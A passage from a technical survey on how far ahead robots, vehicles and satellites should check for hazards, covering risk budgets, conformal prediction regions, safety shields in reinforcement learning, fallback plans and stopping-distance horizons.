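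The theorem in the paper's title is more general but gives less practical guidance. It shows that almost any continuous probability distribution inferred from data will nearly always give some false claim a high probability. The proof uses the claim that the true value lies outside a tiny region that in fact contains it. The paper acknowledges that nobody would choose such a claim on purpose. The theorem therefore can't show whether a particular check is unreliable, but the detection rates do show this for satellites.

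As a remedy, they propose drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position that contains the true position with a known confidence. The operator manoeuvres whenever the two regions overlap, after allowing for the size of the satellites. Balch summed up the standard in C4ISRNET's *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020): "Prove to me this conjunction will not result in a collision." If the regions extend four standard deviations and the errors are Gaussian and unbiased, at most 0.227% of conjunctions would end in a collision.

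NASA's analysts reject that standard in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019). They agree that a low probability based on vague data is not evidence of safety, and they classify such cases as "no conclusion", but they would still not manoeuvre. If all we know about two cars is that both are somewhere in a large car park, they are probably not side by side, though we have no evidence that they are far apart. Manoeuvres also carry risks, such as stuck thrusters, and interrupt scientific work. Operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which is involved in about 95% of potential collisions.

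They tested the proposals on about 11,000 conjunctions of twelve NASA spacecraft. Two days before closest approach, the usual threshold required action in 48 cases and a rule based on overlapping regions required it in 364. An intermediate method, which reduces the assumed uncertainty until the computed probability peaks and then applies the threshold to that peak, required action in 95. Balch and colleagues replied that NASA's approach tolerates "blind risk", though they accepted that current tracking might not allow an acceptable balance between collisions and manoeuvres.

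Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) confirmed the effect in *Confidence in confidence distributions!* but proposed a different solution. They simulated two satellites on course to pass 1.99 units apart, with a combined radius of 2, so they would just collide. As the measurements became noisier, the standard calculation gave increasing confidence that the satellites would miss. Their alternative was a confidence distribution, which analysts calibrate by how often its statements would be wrong over repeated measurements. It gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only about 5% of the simulated datasets.

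Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, showed that this method can still give false confidence in other claims, for example that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5 when it is really 2. They conceded that satellite operators only need to know whether the distance is below a single limit. The method is reliable for claims of that form, so their objection matters little for a collision check.

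Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, applied a related test to 76,225 recorded conjunctions. They note that measurement noise makes objects look farther apart, on average, than they are, which biases the usual collision probability downwards. Their test instead measures how compatible the data are with a miss distance equal to the objects' combined radius. With a threshold of one in 10,000 for both methods, the test flagged 11,576 conjunctions, while the usual probability flagged 315. When they artificially reduced all the standard deviations tenfold, the counts fell to 1,791 and 197, so most of the extra alarms came from imprecise data. None of the recorded conjunctions ended in a collision, so the dataset can't show how many alarms were justified.

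The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when the data support no conclusion. A robot can often wait safely where it is, whereas a satellite that does nothing stays on its possibly dangerous course, so it is more reasonable to demand evidence of safety before a robot moves. A planner could also use NASA's "no conclusion" category for the distant part of a plan, and check that part again when the predictions are more precise.

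### Splitting a risk budget over one plan

A risk budget is the largest probability of harm that a plan is allowed to have. Many planners enforce it by dividing it among the steps. They rely on Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of 50 steps has a risk of at most 0.1%, the whole plan has a risk of at most 5%.

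In a longer plan, each step gets a smaller share of the risk budget and so needs a larger margin. For a Gaussian error and a hazard on one side, a 5% risk requires a margin of 1.64 standard deviations, while a 0.1% risk, each step's share in a 50-step plan, requires 3.09. If the standard deviation stays at 10 cm, the margin rises from 16 cm to 31 cm. If it grows with the square root of the number of steps, it reaches 71 cm at step 50, where the margin is 2.2 m, about 13 times the single-step margin. Most of this increase comes from the prediction error, which grows about sevenfold, while splitting the budget less than doubles the margin. This budget covers only one plan, and risk can also add up over successive plans.

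Boole's inequality always holds, but the sum of the per-step risks can greatly overstate the total risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a parked lorry sticks out into a car's lane, and the car needs 50 steps to drive past it. Each step has a 1% risk of collision, so the sum is 50%, but the risk of the whole manoeuvre is still 1% because every step depends on the same lorry. *Scenario-based motion planning with bounded probability of collision* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2025) points out that the sum keeps growing if the planner divides the same drive into finer steps. The planner may then find no acceptable plan, and the robot may freeze.

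Checking each step against a fixed threshold, without adding up the risks, can cause the opposite error. If an obstacle is equally likely to be at any of 200 places along a path, the risk at each place is only 0.5%. Every step passes a 1% threshold, yet the robot is certain to hit the obstacle. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) avoids this error by using regions called shadows. A 1% shadow contains the whole obstacle with a probability of at least 99%, so a path that stays outside it has at most a 1% risk of collision over its entire length. The method assumes that the obstacles don't move.

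For moving obstacles, de Groot and colleagues limit the risk of the plan as a whole. Their planner samples many possible futures from the predictions, each covering everyone nearby for the length of the plan, and looks for a path that avoids a collision in all of them. The number of samples determines how strong a guarantee it can give for futures it hasn't sampled. A mobile robot and a self-driving car using this planner finished their tasks sooner in simulations with pedestrians than they did with planners that limited the risk separately at each step, and they stayed within the specified risk. But the guarantee depends on the prediction model. If the predictions of a person's position are very spread out, few samples will put that person in the robot's path, and the calculated risk will again be too low.

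### Budgets and thresholds that vary along the plan

A planner can divide its risk budget unevenly among steps. Ono and Williams proposed adjusting each step's share while keeping the total fixed, a method called risk allocation. Suppose a 50-step plan with a 5% budget passes close to a hazard at only five steps. The planner can give the 45 open steps 0.01% each, or 0.45% in total, which leaves 0.91% for each of the five steps near the hazard. The margin at those five steps falls from 3.09 standard deviations under an even split to about 2.36. The open steps need larger margins, but they have enough room. This makes freezing less likely without raising the total risk. It helps much less if the whole plan runs beside a hazard, because then every step needs its share of the risk.

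Chiang and colleagues allow a higher collision probability at later points on the path. In one setting, their planner limits the probability to 1% at each point for the first three seconds. The limit then rises to about 17% at 8.8 seconds, to match the share of the area that the obstacles cover. The planner first looks for a path to the goal that stays within 1% throughout. If it finds none, it extends its partial paths under the looser limit. If that also fails, it accepts any risk and picks the path with the lowest peak collision probability.

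In the most difficult simulated problem, this method's success rate was 46% higher than the best alternative's. The result supports using distant predictions to choose a direction, even when they are too vague for a strict check. But the looser limit doesn't ensure that the later part of the path is safe, so the planner depends on better predictions and a stricter check before the robot gets there. A looser limit also doesn't prevent false reassurance, since it passes even more of the plans that look safe because the predictions are vague.

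### Limits on what the planner will later believe

The usual probability limit also averages over what the robot may observe along the way. Suppose a robot plans to turn a corner. In 90% of cases it will see that the way is clear, and continuing will carry no risk. In the other 10% it will see a crowd, and continuing will carry a 40% risk of collision. The average risk is 4%, so the plan passes a 5% limit even though the planner can foresee that continuing would be far too dangerous if there is a crowd.

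*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) applies the limit to the robot's later beliefs instead. A belief is the probability distribution over possible states, given everything the robot has observed. The planner simulates sequences of future observations and updates the belief after each one. It accepts a plan only if, in a large enough share of those sequences, every belief gives a high enough probability of being safe. If at least 95% of sequences had to meet a 95% safety requirement, the plan to turn the corner would fail, because 10% of the sequences lead to the crowd.

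This rule still allows a small share of bad sequences. Axelrod and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires the risk limit to hold under every possible sequence of observations so that a policy can't "cheat" the definition of safety. Both rules remove the false reassurance of averaging, but they can make the planner reject more plans. Neither corrects a belief that is wrong because the underlying model is wrong.

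Longer safety checks also take more computation, because each possible observation creates another branch to examine. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) reduces wasted computation by discarding unsafe actions during the search and removing their influence on the estimated value of earlier actions. In simulations, the method found much safer actions than the baseline did, even after a very short search.

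### Prediction regions based on recorded errors

The margins above assume that errors are Gaussian, which often isn't true for pedestrians or learned models. Conformal prediction instead sets the margin from the model's errors on recorded data. Lindemann and colleagues test the model on recorded movements that it was not trained on and, for each number of steps ahead, sort its prediction errors from smallest to largest. If they have k recordings and allow a failure probability of d, they use the error at position (k + 1)(1 − d), rounded up, as the radius of a region around the new prediction. The true position will fall outside that region with a probability of at most d, whatever the model or the distribution of its errors, as long as the new situation comes from the same distribution as the recordings.

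A vague model has large recorded errors, so its prediction regions are large, and the planner rejects any plan that comes too close to them. Conformal prediction therefore avoids the false reassurance of a diluted probability, but it can still make the planner freeze. Lindemann and colleagues also use Boole's inequality to split the allowed failure probability across time steps, so the regions grow with the length of the mission as well as with the prediction error. They acknowledge that a plan for the whole mission may be overly cautious or impossible to find.

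Splitting the budget also increases the amount of data required. Allowing a 5% risk on a single step needs at least 19 recordings, but allowing 0.1% on each of 50 steps needs at least 999. With fewer, the formula calls for an error larger than any in the data, so the region becomes infinite and the planner would freeze however accurate its model was.

Replanning eases the first of these problems. Lindemann and colleagues show that the one-step-ahead regions can all hold at once, with the required probability, over the whole mission. The planner still uses larger regions to look further ahead, but its safety guarantee can rest on the one-step regions, which it updates after every observation. It may still fail to find a plan that passes the check.

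The guarantee also assumes that the robot's actions don't change how people move, although Trautman and Krause considered this interaction essential in a crowd. If pedestrians scatter when the robot approaches, regions based on recordings made without the robot may be too small. The same can happen after any change the recordings don't cover, such as the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's experiment.

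## Choosing how far to check

The best safety horizon is long enough to reveal hazards while the planner can still avoid them, but short enough for the predictions to be useful. A simple cost function shows what determines its length.

### A worked example

Let H be the safety horizon in steps, and suppose that the expected cost of choosing it is:

J(H) = 100 exp(−H/5) + (1.1^H − 1)

The exponential part is the penalty for missed hazards. It would be 100 if the planner checked nothing, and falls by 63% with every five steps added to the check. The part in brackets is the penalty for acting on bad predictions, which grows like an error that each step amplifies by 10%.

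| H | Missed hazards | Bad predictions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.8 | 0.6 | 37.4 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 1.6 | 15.1 |
| 18 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 44.3 | 44.3 |

The total is lowest near H = 18, but any horizon from 15 to 22 steps keeps it within 15% of the minimum, so a designer doesn't need to find the exact best horizon. The growth rate of the errors matters more. If each step amplified them by 20%, the best horizon would be about 12 steps, and at 5% it would be about 24.

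Weighting missed hazards 100 times as heavily moves the best horizon only from 18 to about 34 steps, because the cost of bad predictions rises so steeply with the horizon. Each tenfold increase adds about eight steps. The longer horizon is still worthwhile, since with the higher weight a planner that stayed at 18 steps would have a cost of about 278, compared with 36 at the new minimum.

The example assumes that both costs can be measured in the same unit, that each extra step reveals the same share of the remaining hazards, and that the planner can avoid any hazard it finds. It ignores computing time and replanning. It also assumes that bad predictions cause only delays and detours, whose cost doesn't depend on how serious an accident would be. In practice, a long check can also cause accidents, for example when a vague prediction makes a collision look unlikely. If accidents made up a tenth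 of the cost of bad predictions, making all accidents 100 times as costly would move the best horizon from 18 steps to about 26, instead of to 34. If accidents made up all of that cost, the best horizon would stay at 18.

### Experiments with different safety horizons

In *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) tested several safety horizons in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their method, SPICE, tries to keep the system out of unsafe states even while it is learning. SPICE learns a model that predicts one step ahead and, near the current state, replaces it with a simpler linear model that has an error bound. Before each action, a safety check called a shield works backwards from the requirement that the next H states all be safe. It assumes the worst error within the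 bound at every step to find which action sequences are acceptable. If the proposed action doesn't begin any of them, SPICE takes the closest action that does.

The paper illustrates this with a car travelling at 0.9 where the speed limit is 1. Noise can change the speed by up to 0.01 per step, so a two-step check reserves a margin of 0.02 out of the available 0.1. An 11-step check would need a margin of 0.11, which is more than is available. If the car couldn't brake, this check would reject every plan, including coasting, even though a coasting car would exceed the limit only if noise raised its speed by nearly the maximum amount at every step.

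The researchers trained SPICE on ten simulated tasks, including adaptive cruise control and steering a robot around obstacles, using nine random seeds per task and up to 48 hours per run. In most tasks, a horizon of one step gave poor safety because the system could easily reach a state with no safe action left. In one obstacle task, violations kept falling as the horizon grew. In three other tasks, including cruise control, very long horizons led to more violations. Errors from the learned model and its linear approximation accumulated until no sequence of actions could satisfy the shield. SPICE then switched to a simple backup controller, which could not always keep the system safe.

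Anderson and colleagues used a five-step horizon for all ten tasks, though they expected tuning it for each task to work better. On average, SPICE had 89% fewer violations than a standard method that learns without a predictive model, and 73% fewer than a version of SPICE that replaced the shield with a neural network that estimates long-term safety. In one obstacle task, SPICE had 2 violations, the standard method had 708 and the neural network version had 124. But the neural network version did better in three tasks, including cruise control, where it had 137 violations and SPICE had 286. The researchers suggest that the linear approximation may have been too crude, or that some hazards lay more than five steps ahead.

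These results are stronger evidence for the general trade-off than for a horizon of five. The harm from long horizons also depended on the backup controller being weak. A rover that can stop safely when its check rejects every option would lose time instead.

Later experiments also found one step too short, but they differ on how much further is useful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) reports that looking two steps ahead instead of one considerably improved safety and reward in Pac-Man, although computing time grew exponentially with the horizon. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared planning horizons of one, five and nine steps in a simulated task. Five steps did much better than one, but nine eventually only matched five. That planner also estimated the value of what came after its last step, which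 made a short horizon less of a disadvantage.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a network to predict whether a four-legged robot would fall within the next 1, 10, 25 or 50 steps. The one-step version gave too little warning, the 50-step version could be overcautious, and the 25-step version gave the most consistent results. The step counts in these studies aren't comparable, because a step in Pac-Man is a move on a grid, while a walking robot takes many control steps in each stride.

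### Why less data favours a shorter horizon

A theory of the objective horizon helps explain why the best horizon depends on the quality of the model. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied planners that discount future rewards. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its full value, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), so it is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The designer wants a policy (a rule that picks an action in every state) that earns as much as possible over a long horizon h_eval, but the planner may find a better policy by using a shorter horizon h.

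In their analysis, the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, but has to estimate the effects of its actions from n samples of each action in each state. The loss is the difference in discounted reward between the planner's policy and the best one, starting from the state where the difference is largest. Written in terms of h, their bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ:

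loss ≤ R(h_eval − h) + 2Rh² √(ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n))

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon h, depending on what the actions turn out to do.

The term R(h_eval − h) is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon, and it disappears when the planner uses the full horizon. The rest is the loss from errors in the estimated model, which grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as the data increase. Π also grows with the horizon. At h = 1, only the immediate reward matters, so only one policy can be optimal unless there are ties. In a problem with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal if the horizon is long enough. The planner then has many more ways to overfit by choosing a policy that fits chance patterns in its data.

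With the logarithm held constant, the bound is lowest at a horizon proportional to √n, so quadrupling the data doubles the best horizon. But the bound is too loose to set a horizon in practice. For ten states, two actions, h_eval = 100 and 95% confidence, 10,000 samples of every action in every state give a best horizon of about 10 steps. Even at that horizon, the bound on the loss is about 95R, and no policy could lose more than 100R.

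Experiments showed the same pattern with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and estimated models from 5 to 50 short recordings of random behaviour. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with a true horizon of 100. *POMRL* (2022) also found that the best horizon gets longer with more samples.

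Jiang and colleagues also tested a planner that had an exact simulator but could try only a limited number of action sequences. An intermediate planning depth worked best, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of sequences from 5,000 to 100,000. Limited computing power can therefore make a shorter horizon better even when the model is perfect. This may partly explain why Perseverance's 9 m path tree did worse than its 6 m one.

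They propose choosing the horizon by cross-validation. The designer estimates one model from part of the data, plans with it at several horizons, and scores the resulting policies in a model estimated from the rest. In their tests, this came close to the best fixed discount factor for every amount of data.

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) adds two properties of the problem to the analysis: how much the choice of action can change what happens next, and how much better the best state is than the worst. If actions barely affect the future, a short horizon loses little. The results also suggest that shorter horizons may help when the planner can't observe the full state, which is usual outside simulations.

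### Short rollouts and the case for longer ones

Developers also use learned models to generate practice data for training a policy. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proposed many short rollouts, each starting from a recorded real state, in place of long rollouts from the beginning of a task. They bounded how far a policy's real performance could fall short of the performance estimated this way. Their bound simplifies to 2r times the following sum, where r is the largest possible reward and k is the rollout length:

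γᵏp/(1 − γ)² + km/(1 − γ)

Here p measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and m is the model's error per step under the new policy. The recorded states reflect the old policy. A longer rollout reduces the effect of this mismatch but adds more model error. The sum is lowest at a rollout length above zero only if m is smaller than about p. At γ = 0.99, the best length is about 11 steps if m is 90% of p, and about 69 steps if m is half of p.

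An earlier version of the bound assumed that the model's error grows quickly as the policy changes. This bound was lowest at k = 0, which would mean not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error actually grew. The growth was slower when the model had more training data, which made short rollouts worthwhile.

In experiments with a simulated hopping robot, gradually lengthening the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training gave the best results. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these gave worse results than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

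*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* challenges the preference for short rollouts when a system learns only from a fixed dataset. At the end of each rollout, the system adds an estimate of all the reward still to come. This estimate is often too high for actions that the data don't cover. A longer rollout postpones the estimate, so discounting shrinks its error more. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the error shrinks by 5% after five steps and by 87% after 200.

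The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, stops a rollout when the disagreement among 100 models exceeds the highest level found in the training data, rather than after a fixed number of steps. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, at least a quarter of the rollouts lasted 64 steps or more, and in some tasks at least a quarter lasted 512 or more. Lowering the disagreement limit to a level that 10% of the training data exceeded reduced the average score on twelve locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5. The best competing method, which has built-in pessimism about uncertain outcomes, scored 83.6. NEUBAY, which has no such pessimism, therefore needed long rollouts, but other methods could do well without them.

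Planners that replan after every step seem to need to look less far ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon without changing the trained model and found that longer horizons did not consistently increase reward. It concludes that such planners mainly need accurate predictions for about 3 to 12 steps.

The best length thus depends partly on how the system estimates what happens after the last step. Some safety checks use a similar estimate. Earlier shields looked 5 or 15 steps ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a learned estimate of later danger to the end of each rollout, which extends the check without accumulating more prediction errors.

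### What carries over from reward to safety

A less accurate model also makes a long safety check less useful, and more data can make a longer one worthwhile. The formulas for the best horizon don't carry over to safety checks so easily, because they concern average reward. Suppose plan A always earns a reward of 10, while plan B earns 11 but has a one in 10,000 chance of a crash that subtracts 1,000. Plan B earns 10.9 on average, so a planner that maximises average reward will choose it. A safety check that limits the chance of a crash to one in 100,000 would reject plan B however much it earned.

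Penalizing crashes more heavily doesn't solve this. In the bound by Jiang and colleagues, a wider range of possible outcomes increases R, which multiplies both the loss from short-sightedness and the loss from model errors. The possible loss grows, but the horizon at which the bound is lowest stays the same unless Π also changes. A designer therefore can't use the theory to decide how much further to look when the stakes are higher.

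Discounting also makes distant harm count for less. At γ = 0.9, a crash 50 steps ahead gets only 0.5% of its full weight, although it would do just as much damage as a crash at the next step. Ju and colleagues give later falls less weight when they train their predictor, but they do so because the link between a state and a much later fall is less certain.

Rare harms may not appear in the data. If an action causes a crash once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 samples will contain no crash. A model that only counts outcomes will then predict no crashes at any horizon. Cross-validation probably won't reveal the problem, because the held-out data are also likely to contain no crashes. It takes about 30,000 attempts without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

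Learning can make this problem worse, because a system that improves produces fewer failures to learn from. Ju and colleagues store examples of failures separately and include a fixed share of them in every batch of training data. This prevents the predictor from forgetting known kinds of failure, but it can't provide examples of kinds that have never happened. The experiments on safety horizons have a similar limitation. SPICE's 286 violations in cruise control are enough to compare horizons for common failures, but they are little help in finding the best horizon for preventing a one-in-a-million accident.

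Planners can also recover more easily from overlooking a reward than from overlooking a dead end. They can often go back for the reward after replanning, but replanning may come too late to avoid the dead end. This helps explain why one-step rollouts worked well for Janner and colleagues, who used them only to generate training data, while one-step safety checks worked badly in SPICE.

### Fixed and adaptive cut-offs

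The simplest rule is to stop checking after a fixed number of steps, which also makes computing time easier to predict. But how many seconds ahead the check covers depends on the length of each step. If an engineer changes a controller from 10 steps per second to 20, a 30-step check covers the next 1.5 seconds instead of the next 3.

A fixed distance works well when hazards don't move and errors grow with the distance travelled, as they do for Perseverance. It suits traffic less well. A car covers 30 m in 6 seconds at 5 m per second but in 1 second at 30 m per second, and a car waiting at a junction covers no distance even while a lorry approaches. A fixed time is better for moving hazards because the area that a pedestrian or vehicle could reach grows with every second.

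Unlike these fixed limits, an adaptive rule responds to changes in the quality of the predictions, because it ends the check when the estimated uncertainty crosses a threshold. For example, if rougher ground doubles the independent error that each step adds, the check stops after a quarter as many steps.

Much of the evidence for adaptive rules comes from training. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modified the method of Janner and colleagues to adjust rollouts based on estimates of where the model is reliable. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* compared fixed and adaptive rollouts in training a model of a simulated four-legged robot. The adaptive rollouts ran for at least 4 steps, then ended when predictions from five parts of the model differed too much or when they reached 32 steps.

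| Rollouts in training | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Computation compared with fixed 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | – |
| Fixed, 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 66% less |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 72% less |

The errors are in standardised units, averaged over three training runs. Adaptive rollouts gave the most accurate long predictions with the least computation, while fixed eight-step rollouts were slightly better for shorter predictions. The result depended on how the researchers estimated uncertainty. When they used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary, the adaptive rule was clearly active at only one of the three settings. At the other two, the four-step minimum largely determined the length of the rollouts.

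An adaptive rule based on disagreement between models fails when the disagreement is low but the predictions are wrong. On the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's experiment, one-step prediction error nearly tripled, while disagreement fell by 23%. Suppose that error and disagreement both grow with the square root of the number of steps, and that on the normal floor disagreement reaches the limit that ends the check after 50 steps. On the slippery floor, the check would continue for about 84 steps, although the error would reach its normal 50-step level after about six. A lower disagreement limit would shorten both checks, but the one on the slippery floor would still be longer.

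Disagreement can also fall along a single rollout, as Berger and colleagues found when predictions drifted towards familiar situations. A check that got through the first few steps might then never reach its limit. A fixed maximum length would at least make sure the check ends.

Another safeguard is to compare predictions with what happens. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) built a shield that infers hidden properties such as friction from recent movements, uses them to update its predictions, and sets its safety margin with conformal prediction. In simulations that included conditions outside the training range, the method had fewer safety violations than other approaches. But it can adapt to a change only after observing its effects.

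Ending a safety check early can be dangerous even when the estimate of uncertainty is accurate. If a training rollout ends early, the learner only loses some practice data, but if a safety check ends early, the planner may accept a plan without checking the rest of it. In thick fog, for example, a car might be able to predict only one second ahead. If it checks only that second and finds no hazard, it may accept a plan to continue at full speed. The shorter check is safe only if the car also slows down enough to stop within the distance it has checked.

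## What must be true at the last checked step

A plan can be safe at every checked step and still lead to a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 90 m to stop, and its planner checks only the next second of the plan. A lorry blocks the road 110 m ahead. The car will cover 30 m in that second without hitting anything, so the plan passes. But the car will then be 80 m from the lorry, and unless it has room to steer around, it will crash whatever its next plan is.

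*Inevitable collision states* named this kind of state and defined it as one from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what the system does next. The planning textbook page *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a robotic vehicle 2 m from a large wall and heading for it at 100 km/h. The set of such states grows quickly with speed. For a vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² and can't turn, it extends about 64 m in front of the wall at 100 km/h but about 0.6 m at 10 km/h.

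Althoff (2013), in *Safety Assessment for Motion Planning in Uncertain and Dynamic Environments*, illustrates the problem with a car that overtakes another just before the road narrows. The manoeuvre is collision-free until the planning horizon ends, but the car crashes immediately afterwards. He adopts three criteria for a reliable check: it must account for how the robot can move, how everything around it will move, and what happens over an infinite time. A check that covers only a few seconds can still meet the last criterion if every plan it accepts can end in a state that stays safe however long the robot remains there.

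### Keeping a fallback in reserve

The standard remedy is to accept a plan only if the machine can follow the plan's first part with a fallback that stays safe indefinitely. The machine stores this fallback while it carries out the first part. If the next planning round finds no acceptable plan, the machine carries out the fallback.

A proof by induction shows why this works. The claim is that at the start of every planning round, the machine has a fallback that is safe from its current state onwards. This is true at the start if, for example, the machine is parked somewhere safe, because its fallback is to stay there. Now suppose that the claim is true at round n. There are two cases:

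- The planner finds an acceptable plan. The machine carries out the first part, which the check has found safe, and arrives at round n + 1 with the new fallback that came with the plan.
- The planner finds no acceptable plan. The machine carries out the next part of its stored fallback. The rest of a safe fallback is also safe, so the machine still has one at round n + 1.

In both cases the machine stays safe during the round and ends it with a safe fallback, so the claim holds for every later round. The proof holds even if the planner never finds another plan. The guarantee requires checking only the part of the plan that the machine will carry out and the fallback that follows, up to the point where the machine reaches a lasting safe state. Predictions beyond that point can still improve the choice of route.

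Moroncelli and Roveda (2026), in *Certify, Then Select*, prove a version of this for robots that choose among short action sequences proposed by a neural network. They point out that the proof doesn't cover a controller that responds to a failed check with an unchecked correction instead of the stored fallback. Their own system made such corrections in a simulated insertion task. It broke safety limits only in episodes that included one, and never in the 554 episodes made up entirely of checked actions.

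### What the proof assumes

The guarantee is only as good as its assumptions:

- The machine has a safe fallback when it starts.
- Prediction errors stay within the margins until the fallback ends. This includes errors about the machine itself, such as how hard it can brake on a wet road.
- The check accounts for every hazard, including any that the sensors can't yet see.
- The machine can start the fallback in time, and the brakes, motors and computers it needs will work.
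- The state in which the fallback ends really does stay safe.
- The check's definition of harm covers everything that matters, including slow and cumulative harms.

Moving hazards make it hard to find a state that stays safe. A stopped robot won't hit a wall, but a forklift truck can still hit the robot. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* concludes that ensuring safety forever is not possible in general, and achieves it in only two special cases. A robot that avoided every state that might lead to a collision would often freeze in a crowd, so *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* estimates a collision probability for each state instead.

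A weaker guarantee, called passive safety, is that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. Moroncelli and Roveda tested this with a simulated pedestrian who ignored the robot. When the robot used its stored braking manoeuvre, with margins set from whole recorded episodes, its success rate rose from 60% to 81%. The number of contacts didn't fall, but all 50 happened after the robot had stopped. Passive safety is valuable where people can walk around a stationary robot, but much less so on a railway line.

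### Stopping distance and the shortest safe horizon

For a vehicle whose fallback is to brake to a stop, the shortest safe horizon follows from its speed v, its reaction time t and its braking deceleration a. During the reaction time, it travels vt. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The check must therefore cover a distance of at least:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

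*Navigation Regimes for Off-Road Autonomy* (Urmson, 2005) uses the same formula, writes the deceleration in terms of tyre friction, and gives an autonomous vehicle's reaction time as about 0.5 s. The table uses that reaction time and a deceleration of 6 m/s².

| Speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Shortest safe horizon | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 7.5 m | 18.75 m | about 26 m | 3.0 s |
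| 24 m/s (86 km/h) | 12 m | 48 m | 60 m | 4.5 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 15 m | 75 m | 90 m | 5.5 s |

Doubling the speed from 15 to 30 m/s more than triples the stopping distance. It also lengthens the time to stop, so a three-second check that is just long enough in town is too short on a motorway.

Designers can also use the formula to work out how fast a vehicle may go. If its sensors have a range of 60 m, setting d to 60 gives v² + 6v − 720 = 0, so the vehicle may travel at no more than 24 m/s. Doubling the sensor range would raise the limit only to about 35 m/s. If a wet road halved the braking deceleration, the limit with the original sensors would fall to about 17.5 m/s. Stopping distance hardly constrains Perseverance, which would need only a few centimetres to stop from top speed with a reaction time of half a second.

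Swerving can require less distance than stopping. Suppose a car can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² and has to move over by 3 m. If it speeds up sideways for the first half of the manoeuvre and slows down sideways for the second, the manoeuvre takes about 1.7 s at any forward speed. At 30 m/s, the car covers about 52 m in that time, or 67 m with the reaction distance, compared with 90 m to stop. In Urmson's more detailed model, which limits how fast the wheels can turn, the distance also grows roughly in proportion to speed rather than to its square.

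But a swerve is a reliable fallback only if the car always has somewhere to go. Urmson proposes using detailed maps to plan around known obstacles and to set an upper bound on the size of unexpected ones. He argues that human drivers make similar assumptions, such as that a road won't end without warning, because they couldn't drive fast otherwise, and they crash when the assumptions are wrong.

Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018), in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, don't allow this. They call a policy safe only if it avoids a collision in every environment consistent with what the robot has seen. The robot must therefore never enter a state from which it couldn't avoid a collision if all unseen space were solid. They give the example of a robot whose stopping distance at top speed exceeds its sensor range. Even if a map suggests that the way is clear, the robot can't confirm this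 in time to stop, so it must drive more slowly. Urmson's rule allows higher speeds, at a risk that depends on how often the map is wrong. The guarantee from Janson and colleagues doesn't depend on the map, but it assumes that obstacles don't move and that the robot's sensing and control are free of error.

### Fail-safe planning on the road

*Limited Visibility and Uncertainty Aware Motion Planning for Automated Driving* (Taş and Stiller, 2018) applies the strict rule to cars. When the road looks empty, the planner assumes that a vehicle is stopped just beyond the visible range, perhaps at the end of a traffic jam, and limits the car's speed so that it can stop in time. The planner also keeps a margin for errors in the measured position and speed.

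When following another car, the planner assumes that the driver in front immediately brakes as hard as possible. The gap can be shorter than the full stopping distance because the car in front also needs room to stop. If both cars travel at 30 m/s and brake equally hard, the gap has to cover only the 15 m reaction distance and a small separation at rest. That gap would be too short if the car in front hit a stationary lorry and stopped almost instantly.

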